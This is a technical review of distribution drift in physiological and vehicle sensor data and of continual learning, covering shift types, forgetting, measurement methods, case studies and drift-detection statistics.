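# Distribution drift in sensor time series and continual learning: keeping deployed models of physiological and vehicle signals reliable

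## What drift is and what continual learning is

Distribution drift is a change over time in the statistical distribution of the data a deployed model receives, or in how those data relate to what the model predicts. It can affect any model that uses live sensor data, such as one in a wristband that checks for irregular heart rhythms or one in a controller that estimates how much charge a car battery has left. Engineers train these models on past recordings, and the incoming data can stop resembling those recordings when winter comes, the sensor ages, or the wearer starts a new drug. Continual learning is one response. It means training a model on data that arrive in sequence while trying to keep its performance on earlier data. Other responses include recalibrating the sensor, retraining from scratch, and leaving the model alone, which is sometimes best. The choice matters most in safety-relevant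 systems, whose wrong outputs can contribute to injury or death.

### Windows, labels and the joint distribution

Ao and Fayek (2023), in *Continual Deep Learning for Time Series Modeling*, define a time series as a sequence of measurements taken at various times. A model rarely processes the whole sequence at once, so software cuts it into fixed-length windows, which may overlap. For example, a ten-second window of an electrocardiogram (ECG) sampled 250 times a second contains 2,500 numbers. Each window is an input, X, and its label, Y, is the answer the model should give, such as the rhythm class a cardiologist assigns or the glucose value half an hour later.

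The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of window and label occurs. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa et al., 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning inside very small devices and formally defines drift. At each instant t, the observed process yields a pair (x, y) from a distribution pᵗ(x,y), where x comes from a sensor. This distribution is fixed before deployment but may change from then on, and any such change is drift.

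The definition concerns the whole population of windows, so a signal can vary widely without drifting. An ECG jumps with every beat, but there is no drift if this month's windows and labels come in the same mix as last month's. A single odd reading is not drift either. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) excludes random noise because the source that generates the data has not changed.

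### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes in hospital data into three kinds, which apply equally well to sensors. P(Y|X) is the distribution of labels for a given window, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of windows for a given label. The examples below are illustrative.

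| Kind of change | What changes and what stays | In a body | In a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs change in distribution; the right answer for a given input stays the same | Wearers exercise more in summer, so fast heart rates become common, but an irregular rhythm is still an irregular rhythm | Winter brings more cold starts, but a given warm-up curve still points to the same thermostat fault |
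| Label shift | Some answers become more common; the inputs that go with each answer look as before | More wearers have a fever during an influenza wave, and a feverish night leaves the same heart-rate trace as ever | More wheel bearings are worn as a fleet ages, and a worn bearing vibrates as worn bearings always did |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input changes | A patient starts a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and 110 beats a minute now means harder effort | A battery ages, and the same voltage now goes with fewer remaining kilometres |

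Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even though the right answer for each input stays the same. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. The data may concentrate in a region that the training set covered only thinly, where the model learned a rough approximation, or they may enter a region that the training set lacked altogether. A heart-rhythm model trained on adults, mostly at rest, has the first problem when its wearers start running and the second when a children's ward starts using it.

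The categories also overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) depends on P(Y), so a change in how common a fault is also changes the probability that an ambiguous reading indicates one. If the share of worn bearings rises from one in a hundred to one in ten, a borderline vibration is more likely to come from a worn bearing. Worn and healthy bearings still vibrate as they did before, so correcting the model for the new fault rate is enough, whereas a model for the aged battery has to learn a new relation between voltage and range.

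Authors use these terms differently. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, use "real concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X) and "virtual drift" for a change in the inputs alone. Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022), in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning*, note that "shift" usually means a sudden change and "drift" a gradual one, but the three names in the table apply to changes of any speed. Žliobaitė sees little practical value in separating real from virtual drift. That view is defensible when deciding whether a model needs attention, but the distinction matters when choosing training data, because an old window's label is still correct under covariate shift but may be wrong under concept shift.

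### How drift unfolds and where it comes from

In sudden drift, one data source replaces another at a single moment, as when a garage fits a new sensor. Žliobaitė describes gradual drift as a period when both sources are active and the newer one supplies a growing share of the data, as when a hospital replaces its monitors ward by ward. Incremental drift is a long series of tiny changes, such as those from an ageing battery, though many authors call this gradual drift too.

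Drift of any speed can be recurring, meaning the old conditions return, or permanent. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) defines recurring drift by three times t₁ < t₂ < t₃ with C(t₁) = C(t₃) ≠ C(t₂), where C(t) is the distribution active at time t. Seasonal drift is a familiar example and appears in wearable data. *Infradian rhythms of human heart rate reveal distinct multiday cycle periods* found lower average heart rates in summer than in winter across a cohort of 525. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Seasonal Impacts and Depression Associations on Circadian Rhythm*, participants took 394.5 more steps a day in summer than in winter, slept 16.6 minutes less, and reached their daily heart-rate peak 67.9 minutes later. Permanent drift can be as abrupt as a sensor replacement or as slow as engine wear, and seasonal drift can also be abrupt, as when the first frost arrives overnight.

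Žliobaitė counts a season as concept drift only when its timing is uncertain. Even a predictable season can be a problem for a deployed model, since a model trained from April to September has no winter data. In *Adapting to Change*, Raisch, Langtry and colleagues (2025) modelled indoor temperatures in simulated houses and observed that seasonal change does the most harm when less than a year of data is available. It can still cause trouble later, because a regularly updated model may have overfitted to past seasons.

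A change may come from the instrument, the environment, or the person or machine being measured. *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* calls the first of these "first-order drift" (ageing and poisoning of the sensor material) and the second "second-order drift" (the effects of uncontrolled temperature and humidity). For wearables, *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of wearable health monitoring, also includes device models, firmware and where the sensor is worn on the body among the instrument causes. Defects are another instrument cause. *Diabète : des capteurs de glucose en continu rappelés d'urgence partout en France* (Coucke-Haddad, 2025) reported that several batches of FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors were recalled for wrong readings, with seven deaths recorded. Such readings also introduce error into any forecasting model that uses them.

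The source of drift matters because the same change in the data can call for different actions. Suppose a wearer's measured resting heart rate gradually rises by five beats a minute. If the strap is loose, it needs tightening. If there is a heatwave, updating the model may help. If the wearer has an infection, the rise is what the monitor is meant to report, and a model that adapts to it will treat illness as normal.

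A model's own output can also cause drift. *Cyberism Perception–Interaction Layer* gives the example of a cardiac alert that leads the wearer to exercise differently or move the sensor, so later data are collected under different conditions from those that produced the alert. Similarly, drivers who get too many nuisance warnings may start to ignore them or switch them off.

### Continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

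The simplest update is fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on the new data without protecting what it learned before. Neural networks tend to forget their earlier training when updated this way. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks trained on one set of data and then on another drastically forgot the first, even after only a little training on the second. These results contradicted a 1986 speculation by Hinton and colleagues that the many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

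Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier conditions after a network is trained on new data. The network uses the same parameters for both the old and new tasks, and training adjusts them to reduce only the error on the new data, which tends to move them away from the values that suited the old data. Lack of capacity is not the cause, since the same network can learn both tasks when training interleaves them.

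A common demonstration of forgetting trains a network on images of handwritten digits, starting with zeros and ones, then twos and threes, and so on up to eights and nines. Cossu and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning leaves accuracy on the earlier digits close to zero, because the network predicts only the latest pair. Forgetting is usually smaller when the classes stay the same and only the inputs change, as is often the case with sensor drift. The set of heart rhythm classes, for example, is the same in January as in July. Results from digit benchmarks therefore probably overstate how much a heart or engine model would forget over a season.

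Continual-learning methods are usually compared with joint training, which uses all old and new data together. Bagus and colleagues point out that with unlimited resources, storing every sample and retraining before each decision would solve any continual-learning problem. The storage and computation required grow at least in proportion to the number of samples. A company with servers and the right to keep its data may well accept this, and van de Ven and colleagues note that practitioners in industry tend to retrain periodically from scratch. The devices in the survey by Pavan and colleagues have memory on the order of megabytes, which is too little for joint training on the device. Privacy rules may also prevent a hospital from keeping old recordings.

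Methods that work under such limits face a trade-off between plasticity, the capacity to take in new knowledge, and stability, the capacity to retain old knowledge. According to *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013), a system with too much plasticity constantly forgets earlier data, while one with too much stability cannot encode new data efficiently.

*Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning* defines measures of forgetting and stability. Forgetting on a task is the model's best earlier score on it minus its current score, and stability is one minus the average forgetting over earlier tasks. A model that scored 0.90 on winter windows and scores 0.75 on them after a summer update has forgetting of 0.15 and stability of 0.85. A frozen model has a stability of 1 even though it learns nothing new, so plasticity must be measured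 too, based on the score the model reaches on the new task and how many passes through the data it takes to reach it.

### What to keep and what to discard

Measures of forgetting are based on the assumption that old knowledge is worth keeping, but whether it is depends on the drift. A model will need its old knowledge again after seasonal drift, but should discard some of it after permanent drift. Most practical decisions about updating a model depend on which kind of drift has occurred.

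Pavan and colleagues separate a "concept drift regime", in which a model should drop outdated knowledge quickly, from a "continual learning regime", in which it should accumulate knowledge. They give both the same mathematical definition, so the definition cannot determine which regime applies. Their examples are a calibration model that tracks a pressure sensor through environmental changes, for the first, and a brain-machine interface that learns new motor commands and must still recognise the earlier ones, for the second. The regimes differ in how relevant the designer assumes the past to be. Data up to today cannot prove that last July's distribution will return, so the designer has to base that assumption on knowledge of what caused the change, for instance from a maintenance log.

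The same system may need to forget past experience at one time and recall it at another. *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) calls for both abilities, and warns that methods which only discard experience struggle when it becomes relevant again. For their simulated houses, Raisch and colleagues built one method that reuses data from the same season a year earlier and another that drops everything recorded before an event such as a retrofit.

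Seasonal drift does not always require continual learning, however. *Attention-based Experience Replay Framework for Continual Learning of Agnostic Time Series Forecasting* (2026) examines groundwater sensors in France, some of which show a stable yearly pattern. According to the paper, continual learning would probably offer little benefit for these sensors over a conventional model with enough training data, because that data already covers every season. Another sensor in the study, whose readings drift continuously and also jump at one point, is a much better candidate.

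Even permanent drift rarely invalidates everything a model has learned. Cossu and colleagues call the part of the input space that a drift affects its "influence zone", and a mild drift may leave most of the old knowledge valid. Seasonal and permanent drift can also occur together. For example, windows recorded from an electric car last January still show how the car behaves in the cold, but the battery has aged since then.

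The most awkward case is a concept shift that is also seasonal. The same reading has one correct label in winter and another in summer, and a model can learn both only if some input, such as the outdoor temperature, distinguishes the seasons. Without such an input, the old and new labels contradict each other, and Cossu and colleagues warn that methods designed to satisfy all past conditions at once may fail to converge.

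### A worked example: one alarm, two sensor offsets

In this illustrative example, an engine-temperature sensor's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, and their mean is 90 when the engine is healthy and 105 when it is faulty. An alarm sounds above 100. That threshold is two standard deviations above the healthy mean, so 2.3% of healthy readings trigger a false alarm. It is one standard deviation below the faulty mean, so the alarm catches 84% of faulty readings.

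Now the sensor develops a constant offset while the engines don't change. The last two columns are calculated assuming 1,000 healthy readings and 10 faulty ones.

| Sensor offset | False alarms among healthy readings | Faulty readings detected | Total alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 84% | 31 | 97.6% |
| +5 | 15.9% | 98% | 168 | 84.3% |
| −5 | 0.1% | 50% | 6 | 99.4% |

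People notice the offset of +5 because alarms become more than five times as frequent and nearly all of them are false, so somebody soon checks the sensor.

The offset of −5 is far more dangerous and draws no complaints. The system now misses half of the faulty readings, up from about one in six. But alarms become rarer, overall accuracy rises because most readings are healthy, and the share of alarms that are genuine rises from 27% to 79%. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong output or a loss of accuracy that triggers no alarm and shows in no routine metric. To find it, someone has to compare the sensor with a reference thermometer or count the detections among known faults.

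Lowering the alarm to 95 restores the original rates. If the offset is permanent, the old setting of 100 is obsolete. If the offset occurs only in winter, the alarm should be set to 95 in winter and 100 in summer. A fixed compromise at 97.5 would detect only 69% of faulty readings in winter and raise false alarms on 6.7% of healthy ones in summer.

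## How much drift degrades models of body and vehicle signals

The damage in the engine-temperature example was easy to calculate because the offset was known. With a deployed model, engineers seldom know what has changed or by how much, so they have to estimate the damage from recordings. The obvious method, comparing this month's error with last month's, can overstate or understate the damage.

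### Train, freeze, score

A sound way to measure degradation from drift is to train a model on one period, such as a winter, freeze its parameters, and score it on held-out recordings from that period and on recordings from each later period. The measurement also needs a second model of the same design, trained on the later period and scored on the same later test recordings. This step is easy to leave out, but without it, a season that is simply harder to predict looks like drift.

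Let E(i,j) be the error of a model trained on period i and tested on held-out data from period j, with W for winter and S for summer. The rise in the frozen model's error then splits into two parts:

E(W,S) − E(W,W) = [E(W,S) − E(S,S)] + [E(S,S) − E(W,W)]

The difference E(W,S) − E(S,S) is the drift damage, the error that training on summer data would have avoided. The difference E(S,S) − E(W,W) is the change in difficulty between the seasons.

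Suppose a model trained on winter data and never updated forecasts engine temperature with an average error of 2.0 °C in winter and 3.0 °C in summer, while a model trained on summer data has an average error of 2.7 °C in summer. Drift accounts for only 0.3 °C of the 1.0 °C increase. The other 0.7 °C arises because summer driving is less predictable, perhaps because of holiday traffic and air conditioning. Drift is easier to miss when the model's error doesn't rise. If the winter model's error stays at 2.0 °C all year but a summer-trained model would reach 1.4 °C in summer, drift adds 0.6 °C of error that doesn't show up in a chart of the winter model's error.

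This split shows how much of the error an update could remove, not how much harm the errors do. For example, a sensor that is noisier in the cold raises the error of every model, even one trained on data recorded in the cold. The formula counts this added error as difficulty, which retraining will not remove. The user still gets worse readings, and someone may have to improve the sensor or switch the function off.

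Several set-up choices can affect the result more than drift does. The two training sets should be about the same size, or the summer model may do badly for lack of data, making the drift damage look too small. Test windows should come from recordings not used in training. Neighbouring windows from one drive are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets, which makes E(W,W) too low and exaggerates the later rise in error.

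Test periods should also contain whole weeks. According to *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling on Assessments of Statistical Power*, median heart rate was 1.1 beats a minute higher on weekend nights than on weekday nights. The difference between January–February and March–April was only 0.75 beats, so an extra weekend in a test period can cause more apparent drift than two months of real seasonal change.

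### Seasonal changes in wearable data

The largest wearable studies measure how much signals change over a year but do not test how that change affects a model. Their figures still show how much a model's inputs can change.

Resting heart rate changes little with the seasons. Quer, Gouda and colleagues (2020), in *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate*, analysed nearly 33 million daily values from 92,457 Fitbit users in the United States over two years. The average was highest in the first week of January and lowest at the end of July. The difference was only 2 beats a minute, less than the standard deviation of an individual's daily values, which was about 3. A shift of this size would barely affect a model that looks for large jumps from one day to the next, but it could matter for one that averages over weeks to find slow changes, such as declining fitness.

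Activity changes more over the year than sleep does. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026) describes Fitbit data from more than 59,000 participants in a US National Institutes of Health research programme. Over a year, monthly step counts varied by roughly 10% either side of a person's usual level, and sleep duration by roughly 2%. For a typical night of 6.8 hours, 2% is about 8 minutes, so the longest and shortest months differ by about 16 minutes, close to the 16.6 minutes in *Longitudinal Assessment of Seasonal Impacts and Depression Associations on Circadian Rhythm*.

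The same study found larger changes in the timing of daily rhythms. Compared with winter, the daily heart-rate peak came 43.4 minutes later in spring and 24.1 minutes later in autumn, and the most active ten hours began 20.5 minutes later in summer. A model that learned in winter what heart rate to expect at each hour would therefore be wrong on summer mornings and evenings, even if the daily average had not changed.

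Seasonal patterns also vary from year to year. In 2020, participants in the study by Patten and colleagues continued to take fewer steps through March and April, when the count usually rises, and they slept longer, probably because of pandemic lockdowns. Sleep duration returned to its earlier level by the winter of 2023, but step counts had not fully recovered when the data ended that September. Even a model trained on two complete seasonal cycles, from 2018 and 2019, would have been wrong about the spring of 2020.

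Cold weather can also degrade the measurement itself. Most wrist devices measure heart rate by shining light into the skin and recording how the returning light varies with each pulse of blood. The review *Recent Progress in Flexible and Wearable All Organic Photoplethysmography Sensors* reports an experiment by Khan and colleagues on 20 adults. The median pulse signal was 0.0289 volts above 30 °C and 0.0066 volts below 22 °C, less than a quarter as strong.

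At lower temperatures the reading can fail altogether. *In vivo investigation of ear canal pulse oximetry during hypothermia* describes volunteers exposed to air at 10 °C, which cuts blood flow through the hand to less than a millilitre a minute. In some of them the finger signal became so weak that the software measured noise instead of the pulse. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from the ratio between a red and an infrared signal. Noise is about equally strong in both, so the ratio moves towards 1, which the device converts to an oxygen level of about 85%. The volunteers' blood oxygen had not fallen. A model that takes oxygen level as an input would receive an alarmingly low value instead of a missing one, and training it on more winter data of this kind would not recover the lost pulse signal.

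### New devices and new firmware

Apple releases a major new version of its watch software every autumn. In *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement*, Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues (2025) compared wearers' recorded activity in the seven days before and after each upgrade. They also compared the two weeks before the upgrade with each other, when the software had not changed, to measure normal week-to-week variation.

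Recorded exercise minutes rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%) after the upgrade from version 7 to version 8, with no change in the control weeks. After the upgrade from 8 to 9, exercise minutes fell by 9%. People are unlikely to have started exercising more or less on the day they installed new software, so the way the watch calculates exercise had probably changed. The upgrade from 6 to 7 is harder to interpret because exercise minutes fell by 8% afterwards but had risen by 10% in the control weeks just before, so the fall may only be a return to normal. Switching to a new watch had no effect on average, but that result pools 97 switches between many different models, and increases on some could have cancelled decreases on others.

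These jumps are about as large as the seasonal swing in steps, but for each wearer they happen overnight. Participants installed each version within 25 to 31 days of its release on average, so the inputs to a model serving many wearers would shift over a month or two. The cause is harder to identify because a change that arrives every September looks seasonal on a chart, even though the software does not revert in spring. Successive upgrades can also mask each other's effects. A rise of 13% followed by a fall of 9% leaves a net change of about 3%, so comparing data from before and after both upgrades would show almost no change, even though the model received distorted inputs for the year in between.

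*Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior*, a validation study in heart patients, warns that manufacturers frequently update their algorithms without notice, and calls for periodic revalidation. According to *Accuracy of Optical Heart Rate Measurements for 10 Commercial Wearables*, most wearables go on sale without peer-reviewed evidence of their accuracy. In the data that Patten and colleagues describe, participants used 41 Fitbit models, about one in ten participants has no device record, and researchers have no agreed method for handling a change of device. The simplest precaution is to store the device model and software version with every window, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

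### When different people look like drift

For many body signals, the difference between two people is much larger than the difference between two seasons. Average resting heart rate among the Fitbit users ranged from 40 to 109 beats a minute, while the seasonal change was 2. Quer and colleagues found that sex, age, body-mass index and sleep duration together explained at most 10% of the variation between people, so developers cannot correct for it by asking a new user a few questions. *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling* also found that heart rate varied more across its whole population than within about 99% of the individuals.

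In *Systematic Analysis of Distribution Shifts in Cross-Subject Glucose Prediction*, Beten, Lococco and colleagues (2025) trained ten models, each on one person's data, to estimate glucose from wristband signals alone. They tested every model on the same five other people. Each person's recordings covered 8 to 10 days, during which a sensor measured glucose every five minutes and the wristband recorded pulse, movement, skin temperature and skin conductance.

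The glucose models were less accurate than always guessing each test person's average glucose would have been. Their average root mean squared error on each person was between 22.7 and 30.0 mg/dL. Dividing the errors by the standard deviation of the person's own glucose values gives averages of 1.17 to 1.51 for the five test people, whereas always guessing the person's average would score exactly 1. This suggests that a few finger-prick readings to set each person's level might help more than a better algorithm.

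Error also grew with the difference between the two people's glucose distributions, measured with the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares two samples without assuming a particular shape. The statistic's correlation with root mean squared error was about 0.6. It covers only the glucose values, which are the labels. The study did not examine whether the wristband signals also differed, or whether the same signals corresponded to different glucose levels in different people. Its ten-day recordings are also too short to show how much a model decays on its own wearer over months, so the study does not directly compare that decay with the effect of differences between people.

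Differences between patients can easily be mistaken for drift. Suppose a clinic trains a model on patients enrolled in January and tests it on patients enrolled in July. The error might double without any drift, because the patients are different. Testing on the same people in both periods avoids this problem. If that is impossible, the clinic can measure the January model's error on new people in January for comparison.

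The mix of people in a dataset can also change gradually. Patten and colleagues report a median of 6,867 daily steps among participants who brought their own Fitbit and 5,797 among those who received one from the programme, who joined from 2021. The median for everyone together is 6,454, so adding the second group can lower the overall median by 6% without anyone walking less. The researchers suggest that this change in membership partly explains why step counts never returned to their pre-pandemic level. This explanation fits the raw counts better than their seasonal chart, which divides each person's monthly steps by that person's own median and so should remove most of the difference between the groups.

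### EmoPhone: the same sleep, a different mood

*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) contains phone and Fitbit data from students at a Korean university, collected in three waves in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Each wave lasted about four to five weeks, and the students answered short questions about their mood around seven times a day, for a total of 53,139 responses. Only 14 of the 282 students took part in more than one wave, so both the year and most of the people change from one wave to the next. All three waves took place in winter, so seasonal change cannot explain the differences between them, but pandemic conditions varied from year to year.

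The researchers looked for concept shift by grouping participants into short, medium and long sleepers and calculating how often each group reported high valence, meaning a positive mood. In every group, the share was 20 to 25 percentage points higher in 2021 than in 2022. Because the same amount of sleep went with a lower chance of a good mood in 2022, a model trained on the 2021 data would have predicted good moods too often a year later.

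The gap was similar at every sleep duration, so it gives little reason to think that sleep had begun to affect mood differently, even though it looks like concept shift on its own. It suggests instead that the 2021 students reported good moods more often in general. If so, correcting the model for the new base rate could recover much of the lost performance, as it would for the worn wheel bearings. But sleep duration is only one of several thousand inputs, and others might explain the change. Zhang and colleagues caution that the waves differ in their participants, devices, protocol and labels, and that comparing them does not isolate drift over time. In 2022 the questionnaire's scales for stress and for disturbance by a task also changed, from a range of −3 to +3 to a range of 0 to 6, but the valence scale stayed the same.

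The dataset comes with tests of prediction models, scored by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "high" response above a randomly chosen "low" one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the models predict | Average over four labels | Stress only |
|---|---|---|
| Later responses from people in the training data | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Responses from new people in the same wave | 0.568 | 0.554 |
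| Responses from a different wave | 0.542 | 0.525 |

The scores allow something close to the train-freeze-score comparison. Models trained within a wave and models trained on other waves were both tested on almost entirely new people. The difference between 0.568 and 0.542 is therefore a rough estimate of the loss from the change of wave, with most of the effect of new people removed. This loss of 0.026 is slightly smaller than the 0.030 lost in going from familiar to new people within one wave. For stress, the loss from new people was more than twice the loss from a new wave.

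Both figures are imprecise. The models tested across waves could use only the 4,890 features that all three waves share, while each wave has between 8,037 and 10,581, so part of the loss may come from missing features. The scores are also those of the best method for each label, chosen after the results were known. Because every average was below 0.6, the models had little accuracy to lose. A heart-rhythm model that starts near 0.95 could lose far more or hold up far better, and we can't predict which from the EmoPhone results.

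### Battery power in an electric car

Vehicle signals have an advantage over mood reports because the true value is often recorded automatically. In *On-Device Adaptive Battery Power Prediction for Electric Vehicles*, Bhatnagar, Paule and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast how much power a car's battery will deliver one, two or three seconds ahead, which could help a controller reduce other loads before a peak. Their data came from 72 real trips in a BMW i3, in summer and winter. They held out one random trip from each season as unseen test data, then split every other trip, with 70% of its data going to training and 30% to an ordinary test set.

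The models did much worse on the trips set aside from the dataset than on the test set. Averaged over models and forecasting horizons, the error was about 184% higher on the summer trip and about 46% higher on the winter trip.

These figures show how much worse a model can perform on a new drive than on its test data, but they don't isolate the effect of season. The training data already covered both summer and winter, and one trip cannot represent a whole season. The ordinary test data came from the same trips as the training data, which makes the baseline look better than it would on new trips. Bhatnagar and colleagues attribute the rise to a shift in the data, and they show that power values on the two trips were distributed differently from those in training. But a trip with more hard acceleration is also harder for any model to predict, and they did not train a comparison model on similar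 trips.

The researchers then let four of the models adapt in two ways. In online adaptation, the model makes a forecast, waits one to three seconds for the true value, and takes one training step on that example at a tenth of the original learning rate. The researchers score each forecast before the model trains on that example, which keeps the test fair. In offline adaptation, the model makes 100 training passes over the whole trip afterwards, at the original learning rate.

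| Model | Online: average error reduction | Online: worst and best case | Online: cases that got worse | Offline: average error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNPTS | 0.26% | −0.46% to 1.40% | 3 of 6 | 3.83% |
| MLP | 0.53% | −0.50% to 2.23% | 1 of 6 | 6.71% |
| TiDE | 1.76% | 0.12% to 4.95% | 0 of 6 | 7.48% |
| BiTCN | 2.33% | −1.24% to 7.49% | 1 of 6 | 9.48% |

Online adaptation cut the error by an average of 1.2% across all 24 combinations of model, horizon and trip, but made predictions worse in five of them. The best and worst results both came from BiTCN, a small convolutional network, on the same summer trip. Its error fell by 7.49% when forecasting one second ahead and rose by 1.24% when forecasting two seconds ahead. Bhatnagar and colleagues blame stochastic gradient descent, the method that makes each small training step, because it can settle on a poor solution. The losses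 are small, but detecting them in a deployed model would require running a frozen copy alongside it.

Offline adaptation cut the error in every case, by up to 14.88%. However, the researchers scored each model on the trip it had just trained on, so this figure measures how closely a model can fit a past trip. The benefit on the next trip could be smaller.

The offline result can stand in for the missing comparison model because the offline model was fitted to the trip itself. That fitting reduced the error by only 14.88%, from 2.84 to 2.42 times the test error. Most of the excess error on the summer trip therefore probably came from a harder trip and a test error too low to be a fair baseline, which an update could not correct. This is an estimate, since a longer or better-tuned training run might have reduced the error further.

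Computing power was another limit. At the one-second horizon, one training step on a 150 MHz processor took 1.6 seconds for MLP and 4.1 seconds for TiDE, too long to finish before the next forecast. A 1.2 GHz Arm processor took less than 0.2 seconds for either model.

### A ship's compressor in winter and summer

A study of a naval air compressor comes closer to a real seasonal test because its models were trained on data from only one season. In *Impact of Environmental Temperature Variation on Vibration-Based Fault Detection for Air Compressors*, Dingley, Eklund and colleagues ran the compressor in a US Navy laboratory once in winter and once in summer. They recorded its vibration 10,000 times a second in eight conditions, including normal running, two kinds of air leak, a worn piston, and restricted flow of air or cooling seawater. They then trained random forests, which are classifiers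 built from many decision trees, to recognise the condition from how the vibration's power was spread over frequencies in each recording.

The model trained on winter data performed poorly on summer data, and vice versa. A model trained on both seasons did much better. Dingley and colleagues present the accuracies only in charts and don't state an overall accuracy in the text, so the size of the loss is hard to compare with other studies.

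Their explanation is that cold air is denser and changes the load on the compressor, while warmth thins the lubricant and makes parts expand, which alters the clearances in bearings and shafts. The frequencies that best separated faulty from healthy running differed between winter and summer. For a model that uses only the winter frequencies, this is more serious than a change of level, because its inputs may not include the information it needs in summer.

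All three models, including the one trained on both seasons, failed to detect restricted inlet air, so drift cannot be the main cause. The researchers suspect poorly placed sensors or a fault too slight to measure. They also found that a seawater restriction meant to be 50% had reached only about 15%, which explains why the models mostly classified it as normal running.

With only one session per season, the design cannot separate the effect of season from anything else that differed between the two sessions, such as the severity of each induced fault. Testing the winter-trained model on a second winter session would help. If the model did well, temperature would be the likely cause of the summer failure. If it did badly, other differences between sessions might explain the failure.

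### Where the evidence is thin

Few public datasets cover several years, and those that do tend to lack something a drift study needs. Among the datasets that Zhang and colleagues compare with their own, GLOBEM covers four years, but only ten weeks of each, with weekly questionnaires as labels. The College Experience Study followed students for four years and kept 123 of them for the full period. The All of Us data cover 14 years but contain only the summaries that Fitbit's software calculates, so researchers cannot check the raw signal to see whether a change came from the wearer or the software. The glucose recordings last about ten days per person, and the electric-car data come from one type of car.

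Machine faults are even scarcer. Real compressor failures are rare and come with little warning, and Dingley and colleagues say that causing them on working ships is impractical and potentially unsafe. Researchers are therefore left with laboratory faults, which are usually cleaner than real ones and begin when researchers choose.

Researchers also remove data that a deployed model would have to handle. The resting-heart-rate study counted only days when people wore the device for at least 20 hours. EmoPhone excluded anyone with less than half of the expected sensor data or a response rate below 30%, and Zhang and colleagues note that this probably removed people with less stable moods. Such filters are reasonable for describing a population, but gaps in wearable data are rarely random. Someone who feels ill may take the watch off, leaving a health monitor without data when the wearer most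 needs monitoring.

None of these studies followed a model in real service, where its predictions influence what people do and nobody removes bad days from the data. The electric-car models ran on processors like those in a vehicle but used data from recorded trips. Bhatnagar and colleagues say the models' practical value still has to be tested within a complete battery management system.

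## Detecting drift and telling a season from a permanent change

Engineers can measure the damage from drift by comparing a frozen model with a freshly trained one, but only once labels for the later period have arrived. A deployed system may run for months without labels, so engineers usually look for drift in the inputs first. A statistical test can show that the inputs have changed. Engineers need a further comparison to tell whether a season, a repair or an ageing part caused the change, and they need labels, or an assumption in place of labels, to tell whether the model has become less accurate.

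### Reference window, statistic and threshold

The designer of a drift detector chooses a reference window (a stretch of data that represents normal conditions), a statistic that measures how much recent data differ from it, and a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one signal at a time. If F(v) is the share of readings at or below the value v, the statistic is the largest gap between the two windows' shares:

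D = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is 0 for identical windows and 1 for windows whose values don't overlap. If a person's daily resting heart rate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 beats a minute, a rise of 2 beats gives a D of about 0.26. Detecting that rise at p = 0.01 takes roughly 80 days of data in each window. With 10,000 readings in each window, the test would flag a rise of less than 0.2 beats, which is too small to matter to a wearer or doctor. These figures assume independent readings, but neighbouring sensor windows are not independent, so the calculated p-values are too small.

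Testing signals separately can miss a change in how they go together. A wearer's heart rates and step counts may each have the same distribution as before, even though the fast heart rates now occur while the wearer is sitting still. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares several signals at once. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two readings are:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

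The statistic is close to zero when both windows come from the same distribution. To set a threshold, software can shuffle the readings between the windows many times and record how large the statistic becomes by chance.

The energy distance is closely related to MMD but uses distances instead of similarities. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics*, calculate it as (2A − B − C) / 2A, where A is the average distance between readings in different windows and B and C are the average distances between readings within each window, counting each reading's zero distance to itself. For reference readings of 60 and 61 and new readings of 62 and 63, A is 2, B and C are both 0.5, and the result is 0.75.

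Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) does not need a fixed reference. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes it as searching a variable-length window of recent observations for statistically significant differences between sub-windows. After each new reading, the software splits the window at different points and compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it reports drift and drops the oldest data. This works well for a sudden permanent change because the outdated data disappear, but less well for a season, because by January the window no longer contains readings from July or the previous January.

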